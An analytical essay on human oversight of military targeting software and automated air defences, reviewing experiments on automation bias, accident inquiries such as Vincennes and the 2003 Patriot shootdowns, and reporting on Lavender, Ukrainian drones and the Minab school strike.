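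However, about half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not in itself automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to a well-tested system. The curve is therefore better evidence of who listens to AI than of who makes mistakes because of it. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

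Three years after the original survey, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured automation bias directly, defining it as switching to the AI's answer when that answer was wrong. They counted only the easier rounds, in which the picture had enough information to reveal the error.

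The cadets made this mistake in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent. The figures rise to 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when only the rounds with wrong advice are counted and the results are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Even these percentages can't be used directly in the worked example, since they leave out people who chose the wrong answer first and kept it because the AI wrongly agreed with them.

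Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft and so had less reason to take advice. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also all at an American academy and took part in 2025, while the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots.

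The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the aid, whether AI or human, as extensively tested, which is arguably better evidence of good judgement. The matched group from the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested aids.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups. This comparison is misleading. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so the figure implies that people kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those rounds. But the cadets were good at the task, so the AI's advice probably matched their answer most of the time and they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer may reflect confidence instead of distrust. Their experiment therefore provides a fair amount of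 evidence about automation bias but very little about aversion.

### Evidence that people trust machines too little

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has the most relevant participants, 2,015 Israeli military personnel who worked with a replica of an AI system used in real targeting. Its abstract, reproduced by the security technologist Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in two experiments, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

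Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study.

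This seriously challenges the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes, but a difference in trust between two sources does not show how many wrong targets people approve. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the targets proposed by human analysts and 70 per cent of those proposed by software. They trust the software less, but if half its targets are wrong, they still trust it far too much. If the software is less reliable than the analysts, some of the apparent aversion to it is good judgement.

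Attitudes to the enemy may also matter, and more trustworthy software would not change them. According to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments under Schneier's post, participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

A 2023 pilot study by a team in Australia suggested that AI labels on a screen have some influence on moral decisions. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on 81 cadets and found that a machine's advice made hardly any difference.

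Each cadet played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect a patrol and watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone, and the cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of image-recognition software, and others had no labels. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers thought the footage might have been too easy to interpret, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets, but the labels still had no significant effect.

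One character carried an oddly shaped camera in some clips and a rifle in others. The researchers' statistical model put the chance of a correct decision at 94 per cent if he held the rifle and 32 per cent if he held the camera, when the footage was clear, he was in uniform and the label on the screen was wrong. The model therefore predicted that most cadets would wrongly choose to shoot him when he held the camera. Replacing the wrong label with a correct one made no difference in the model, even though the cadets needed help with the camera clips.

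The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels, although doing so looks like algorithm aversion. Half the labels were wrong, which made them useless for choosing between two options. The briefing also warned that the labels could be inaccurate, according to Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Real targeting software would presumably be right much more often, and people might treat it differently.

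The experiment was also too small to rule out an important effect. For the man with the rifle in the blurred clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, but with 27 people this difference was not statistically significant.

The cadets' own accounts did not match the measurements. For the blurred clips, cadets said in 45 per cent of their answers about wrong labels that the label had made their decision worse, though the analysis found no significant effect. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask soldiers about trust. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, for example, describes a survey that tests what makes American service members willing to work with AI, but their willingness does not show how often they would catch its mistakes.

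### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether people had anything better to rely on than the machine's advice. In Holbrook's experiment they had only a fading memory. The Australian cadets could watch the person and mostly trusted what they saw, even when it misled them. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when more of the aircraft was hidden.

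Time pressure could have a similar effect, but these experiments hardly tested it. Horowitz and Kahn varied both the time available and how much of the aircraft people could see, but their reported result for difficulty does not separate the two. Some Australian cadets complained that the 20-second clips were too long and gave them no sense of urgency. This gap matters because armies adopt targeting software largely to make decisions faster.

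Expertise seems to protect people from bad advice more than it helps them use good advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who did better during practice changed their answers slightly less often. Hood (2023) studied people working with AI aids and found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were more explainable. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so experts may lose some of the benefit of a good system.

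A machine's record also affects how much people trust it. The Australian cadets lost trust after one visible error. A long run of success can increase trust and lead people to miss mistakes. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

The worked example suggests why. If the software improved until only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the alert reviewer kept the same rejection rates, she would reject 6 wrong targets and 99 valid ones, so only about one rejection in eighteen would be justified. She would find it hard to keep rejecting targets with that record, and her commander might tell her to stop. Fewer wrong targets would get through than before, but the reviewer would contribute less and less to that result.

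High stakes can make people more or less willing to follow a machine. The Israeli personnel became warier of software when more civilians were at risk, but Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly to feel less guilty if things go wrong. The type of mistake people fear probably matters too. An officer planning an air strike can often refuse and look again later, but a missile-defence crew that wrongly refuses may die. Such crews might therefore accept doubtful warnings more readily. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft after automated identification errors.

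Explanations removed the gap between software and human analysts in the Israeli research. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* attributes this to more thoughtful evaluation. An explanation helps only if it makes people accept more of the right targets without accepting more of the wrong ones. A plausible explanation of why a building is a command post could persuade an officer whether or not it is true. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

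They report that the best designs make users check the output independently. For example, an officer could see the video and the time of the last sighting, and record her own judgement before she sees the software's score. People in the aircraft experiments also had to answer before they received advice, which probably made them less likely to accept wrong advice. An officer whose software starts by proposing a target never forms an independent first opinion, so she may accept wrong advice more often than the West Point results suggest.

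### Ten decisions in twelve minutes

The median West Point cadet finished the whole survey, including all ten aircraft, in 12 minutes. An officer in a war may review targets every day for months. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether reviewers become exhausted, develop shortcuts or get used to killing. The tired reviewer in the worked example is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how quickly an alert reviewer would become that tired.

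Wrong recommendations were also much more common in the aircraft and Australian experiments than they should be in war. People have many chances to notice errors and stay suspicious when half the advice is wrong, but if the error rate is one in a hundred, an officer may see only good recommendations for a whole shift. This is another reason to think the experiments understate automation bias. They could also overstate it, because a volunteer who knows that nobody will die may take less care than an officer would.

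A volunteer also has no commander who wants more strikes. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) cites a former senior American military official who said that about two weeks into a conflict, staff are working through their prepared list and "demanding targets". An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its proposals if she has no time to check them or expects trouble for refusing. Reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds on some of the Lavender system's proposals are therefore compatible with the finding that Israeli personnel distrust such software.

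Kahn and colleagues also argue that if an army instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the institution and not from anyone's automation bias. Testing people one at a time won't reveal this institutional cause.

The aircraft experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which a system fails to warn of something and the person doesn't look for it, because people could change their answers only after receiving advice. In the case of the drone hunting rocket launchers, the software might label the launcher correctly but miss the bus beside it, and an officer who accepted the label might approve an unlawful strike.

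Finally, no enemy was trying to deceive the reviewers in the aircraft and Australian experiments. An enemy can falsify the evidence as well as the recommendation. If a decoy launcher looks exactly like a real one on her screen, the alert reviewer will reject it only 10 per cent of the time, the same rate at which she rejects valid targets. If all 100 wrong targets are decoys that good, she will approve 90 of them instead of 40.

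Armies could get much better evidence by inserting known false targets into long exercises and recording how many each reviewer catches, hour by hour. They would also have to count the valid targets that reviewers reject. Airports already test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

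## Accident investigations of supervised air defences

Air defence crews have sometimes faced real equivalents of the experiments' planted false targets, when their equipment or colleagues labelled a friendly or civilian aircraft as an enemy. After crews fired, official investigators reconstructed their decisions from recordings and interviews, in one case almost to the second. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, these crews believed that waiting could kill them. In each accident below that has a published inquiry, a person decided to fire, so a rule that only required human approval would not have prevented it.

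### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system used radar and computers to track aircraft and guide missiles, and it recorded what its sensors measured. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. Times in the table are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

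| Time | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, sending a civilian code | Labelled it unknown and assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | 34 | Climbing through 6,160 feet; civilian code only | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing through about 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
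| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire; warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 15 | Climbing through about 11,000 feet | Soon afterwards, began reporting that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | Climbing through 12,950 feet | Launched the first of two missiles |

The false military code came from a feature of the identification equipment. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed near the airport, which military aircraft also used. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship.

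The altitude error is harder to explain, because the man who called out the descent had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was already convinced the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought the man might have read out distances that others took for altitudes. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own display, and the large screens that the captain relied on did not show altitude.

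Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing the gun battle, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment across the control room. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

Other people had chances to prevent the shot. One officer saw the aircraft climbing and called out that it might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. The anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the airline timetable. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor missed the flight partly because the room was dark,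 the timetable involved two time zones and the airliner was late. The crew broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening to the emergency channel.

Fogarty recommended letting crews show altitude on the large screens, making the identification equipment follow a selected aircraft, and training crews in exercises that include simulated airliners. He did not recommend disciplining anyone. Crist gave the air adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn.

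### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a Patriot battery, an American ground-based missile system, correctly read a display that was wrong. Late on 22 March 2003 GMT, it showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them in Kuwait. They sent an electronic identification query and received no reply, so they fired. They shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen.

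The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

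Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent matched those criteria. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, write more generally that rule-based systems can follow only the rules they are given and often perform poorly in unpredictable settings. A crew member who knew that friendly jets were landing nearby could have compensated for a bad rule, but this crew knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached headquarters only through another battery's radio.

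Identification failed on both sides. The Tornado's encrypted transponder probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, so the airmen didn't know to follow the procedure for a failed transponder. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

By May 2004 the British were making changes, including a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure and an identification check for each aircraft after take-off. The RAF board could change British aircraft and procedures, but it could only ask liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did about Patriot.

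On 2 April 2003 two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004). The RAF board did not investigate his death, which may have had different causes.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet survived by ejecting moments before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

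Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night. Aegis operators on Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets had been tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so that its helicopter could land, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

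The ship's identification equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the people on watch did not know it was faulty. The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had also been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The lack of a friendly signal was therefore poor evidence of an enemy, but the crew had no reason to discount it.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also faulted crew members for trusting the ship's technology too much and failing to voice concerns. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Station HYPO's commentary on the accident, describes an operator who recognised a jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. If this account is right,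 the operator might have prevented the shot by reporting the jet aloud.

After a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," the officer responsible for the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg fired both missiles within a minute or two, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. The delay was still dangerous because the crew had targeted a third jet, though they did not fire at it.

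Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. TWZ reports that the Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. Officials found that the software problem affecting identification was also present on other ships, and not only cruisers.

Friendly fire continued in 2026, but no formal inquiry into that year's cases appears to have published findings. An American pilot ejected after Kuwaiti friendly fire about a month before a missile hit another jet he was flying over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. That accident did not involve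 a ship or ground battery.

### Did people need more authority?

The people who fired already had the authority to hold fire. Rogers had used it once, when he turned down his air adviser's request to fire at 20 miles. The regional commander's approval added little protection, because he had no live data link to Vincennes and could judge the aircraft only from the crew's reports. The crew had mistaken an airliner for an F-14, and he approved the attack on that basis.

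Flight 655 might have survived if the officer who suspected it was an airliner had been able to pause the launch while someone checked its altitude. But pausing could be fatal if a real missile were approaching. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, American commanders told their captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The power to pause would also have done little for the Patriot crew, who apparently had no doubts. They needed information that could raise doubts, such as a picture of the friendly aircraft around them.

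I would put more weight on information than on rank. On Vincennes, a display a few feet away showed independent evidence against the reported descent. The Patriot crew would have needed a working link to headquarters for similar evidence.

### Were people the weak part?

The Vincennes shootdown is the best case for blaming people, because Aegis had the airliner's altitude and civilian code right throughout. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". This supports the claim that frightened people can distort good information, and it could lead readers to conclude that an automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner.

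That conclusion is incomplete, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. An automatic version would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings. If its programmers had used the crew's plan, to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, the system would have fired earlier than Rogers did. A rule that spared climbing aircraft would have saved Flight 655, but an enemy pilot who learned of the rule could also climb to avoid being fired on.

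Senior officers disagreed about how much the human error mattered. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as a possible enemy even without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, correcting the crew's mistakes might not have saved the airliner, and the larger problem was the procedure of assuming that an unknown aircraft was hostile.

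The Tornado accident fits the theory badly. The computer misclassified the aircraft, and a battery that fired automatically on the same criteria would have destroyed it at least as quickly. The crew failed by relying on the classification without applying their own judgement, much as their training encouraged. On Gettysburg, faulty equipment and poor teamwork made each other worse.

These accidents support combining people and machines more than removing either. Software could have warned the Vincennes crew that a reported descent contradicted the radar, which is the kind of help Ramos wanted in Afghanistan. But similar software would not have helped the Patriot crew if it used the same faulty criteria as the system they were supervising.

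### What inquiries miss

Although the inquiry was detailed, analysts could not recover some of the most important evidence, including what Rogers, his air adviser or his tactical action officer did at their displays. Several of the crew wrongly remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when they fired. For one of them, Fogarty traced that figure to a reading 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's investigation also contradicted Crowe's initial public statements that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor.

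Official summaries can also stress different causes of the same accident. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the Patriot's misidentification of the Tornado to the jet's failed transponder. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, most of them about Patriot or how commanders used it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg accident to poor joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion, but its short summary omits the faulty identification equipment.

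The verdicts on the two captains are not directly comparable because the captains were judged by different standards. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time", which included his crew's false reports. Investigators judged Gettysburg's captain against all the information available to him. Rogers might have fared worse under the second standard, since the correct altitude was available on his ship.

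Inquiries study failures, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. Nobody opens an inquiry when an operator doubts a warning, checks it and lets an airliner pass. The Vincennes investigation provides some of the missing data. American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the accident, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. This helps explain why the crew expected a military aircraft, but an error rate cannot be calculated from one shootdown and 150 challenges, because more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week and most were never challenged. Challenges could also be dangerous when no one fired. On 8 June, a British Airways flight obeyed an American warship's instruction to turn and almost hit another airliner.

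The Gettysburg figures have the same problem. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, but calculating a rate of mistaken attacks would require knowing how often friendly aircraft flew near a ship that was ready to fire, including the times its crew almost fired.

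## Reports of human control in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Rear Admiral Fogarty could compare the Vincennes crew's recollections with the data Aegis had recorded. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran. Most public knowledge of these strikes comes from officials, journalists' sources and the remains of weapons.

These sources vary in reliability. An official statement is good evidence of a government's policy, but officials have an interest in claiming that their forces follow it. Investigators can compare several kinds of evidence if the armed forces cooperate. Anonymous witnesses may speak more freely than named ones, but readers can't check whether they were in a position to know what they describe. Wreckage shows which parts a weapon carried, but usually not what its owners had programmed it to attack.

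### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is software that the Israeli military has used in its search for members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects. They said some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check the target was a man.

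The officers also said that the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred suspects by hand early in the war, and that the army had accepted the result as good enough for large-scale use.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

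The denial and the officers' account conflict less than they seem to. Software that cross-references phone records and other intelligence could also produce a rating, so the two sides may be describing the same program in different terms. An army can also require an independent examination that its officers spend only 20 seconds on. The military's statement is good evidence that the rule exists, but the officers were describing what people did in practice.

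The officers' evidence is better for the 20-second approval time than for the 10 per cent error rate. An officer who approved targets knows roughly how long it took, and several gave similar accounts. The error rate came from a check that most of them probably did not carry out, and the army has not published the sample or its definition of a militant. If the rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. Nobody outside the military knows whether it did, or how many of those people the army attacked.

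What a reviewer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. A reviewer who only checks whether each target is a man rejects five of the wrong targets and approves the other 95. Spending five minutes per target on the same question would not catch those 95, because they are men. To catch them, the reviewer would need to see why the software marked each one and have other evidence to compare that with.

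The 10 per cent figure also doesn't measure harm to bystanders. The officers told Abraham that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The military said it does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. If the officers are right, a decision about proportionality led to most of the civilian deaths in some strikes, even where Lavender had identified the militant correctly.

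*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) adds a problem that the experiments on automation bias did not test. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, considers the reporting on Lavender politically contested and uses it only as an illustration. He distinguishes between an officer who sees several options and trusts the software's recommendation too much, and one who sees only the option the software selected. The second officer would not see the alternatives even if she were more sceptical.

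### How terminal guidance works in Ukraine

Jamming has been the main reason for automation in Ukraine. Pilots fly small attack drones by video and often lose the radio link near the target, where jammers are active or the drone has dropped behind trees and buildings. Terminal guidance takes over for this last part of the flight. The pilot points the camera at a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The drone's computer stores the image, finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

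The pilot has chosen that particular vehicle, much as the soldier with a Javelin does, so the American directive would normally treat the drone as semi-autonomous. The pilot can't change their mind after locking on, but this period is usually brief. A drone maker quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds, so a pilot who has to lock on from closer gives up control for less time than that.

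The drone can also lose the target. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Ukrainian maker, who had been testing such drones for almost two years, called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said it had trouble following moving targets. These are fairly strong sources, because the footage shows the failure directly and a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its products. They do not establish how often the drones fail, because armies choose which videos to release.

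Choosing a target is a different task from terminal guidance. The drone compares what it sees with a stored description, as the launcher-hunting drone does in the example mission. Both tasks can use the same camera and computer, so someone looking at the drone from outside may not be able to tell which one its software performs.

Jamming creates pressure to move from terminal guidance to drones that find their own targets. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch. Terminal guidance is useless if the pilot loses the video feed before a target appears, so the drone would have to navigate to the area and find something to attack by itself.

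Both armies also countered jamming with fibre-optic drones, which unroll a thin cable behind them as they fly. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The Institute for the Study of War found that in 2024 and early 2025 both sides shifted effort to these drones while image recognition was still unreliable. This weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to remove the pilot, at least within the cable's range.

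### Drones that may choose their own targets

Ukrainian officials have said their policy is that people decide on strikes, but their descriptions of new weapons fit that policy less well. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced a "mothership" drone that could use two smaller drones to autonomously find, identify and strike targets up to 300 kilometres away. The policy and the announcement are compatible if a person still approves each strike or picks each target beforehand. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was, because it was still being tested in combat.

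A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six and had coloured wings so that the drones could recognise each other. It reportedly found, classified and selected targets, and needed no operator to authorise the final strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day. The expert is from one of the two countries at war, and the drone's camera and computer are easier to confirm from wreckage than the rules in its software.

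Even so, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale in early June 2025, though that conclusion is now 18 months old. At 30 to 50 launches a day, Russia would already have been using about 900 to 1,500 of the group-flying drones a month, many for a test but few compared with the number of ordinary drones in the war.

The most notable evidence since then is a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone used in large numbers, that hit a Ukrainian facility in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the one Ukraine recovered had no visible control antenna and carried only a camera and a computer. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said the same equipment had previously appeared only on the V2U, another Russian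 attack drone. He concluded that navigation, finding targets and attacking were becoming autonomous.

His evidence supports part of that conclusion. If the drone had no antenna, rather than one that had broken off or was hidden in the airframe, no pilot could have steered it during its flight. But the drone hit a fixed facility, so someone could have chosen the building before launch and loaded a route and a picture of it. The drone would then only have had to find its way there, much as a cruise missile does. An analysis of the software would show whether the drone could attack targets that nobody had chosen, but nobody has published one. No independent laboratory has confirmed which processor the drone used, either.

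The June 2025 finding probably understates what Russia is doing now. An army that wanted many more drones with this equipment would move it from a specialised model to a cheap, common one, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote in 2026 that autonomous drones had already killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine. But one recovered Molniya cannot show how many such drones Russia flies, and neither source gives a figure. Evidence that terminal guidance is widely used is also easy to confuse with evidence that drones are choosing targets, because journalists often call both "autonomous".

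### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the image-recognition project and now combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them. Their statements are convincing on the basic fact that the military used AI heavily, since the officials described it with some pride.

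*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck 13,000 targets in its first month. That averages about 430 a day, or 18 an hour, less than half the rate of the first 24 hours. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, found that the United States and Israel reported hitting more targets in the first 100 hours than the American-led coalition had in its first six months against Islamic State, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

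These rates do not measure how carefully anyone reviewed a target. Planners may have examined a missile base for months before the war. Admiral Cooper promised that people would make the final decisions, but the Pentagon has not published how many proposals those people rejected.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Feldstein is a named expert, but he was not describing strikes he had seen. His point matters for human control because an officer who stops to question a target will look slow if commanders judge the targeting team by how many targets it produces.

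### What investigators have established about Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that more than 150 people died, about 120 of them children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, but news organisations disagree about whether that includes the adults. Four months later, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

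The evidence that the missile was American is strong. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March but offered no evidence. The next day Bellingcat, which investigates using public images and data, said it had authenticated a video of an American Tomahawk missile striking beside the school, according to ProPublica. US military investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were likely responsible, and the UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the same. The three groups worked from at least partly different evidence, and the US military had a strong interest in finding otherwise.

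The UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A Revolutionary Guard compound stood nearby, but the mission ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the compound. If so, the missile worked correctly and hit the building someone had chosen. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school.

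Investigators and officials mostly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The mission blamed the United States for not updating it or confirming that the building was still a military objective. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission judged this worse than negligence because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court would require.

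Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The facts support this if the armed forces had newer pictures or could easily have obtained them. Officers are expected to check old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against imagery or data from the agency that handles satellite pictures, according to The New York Times (2026).

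### What officials and critics allege

Explanations of why the mistake wasn't caught are less certain. People familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that officials had mistaken the building for an arms depot. They spoke anonymously, but the newspaper interviewed more than a dozen people. According to Reuters, the UN mission reported that American intelligence had indicated a senior Iranian commander was at the site. These two reasons for attacking are hard to reconcile unless the planners believed both.

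The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes the mistake partly to flaws in military databases, and reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the old database and its replacement, which is behind schedule. The agency did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them. An official quoted by KEYT, a California television station, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but by mid-September the Pentagon had not published them.

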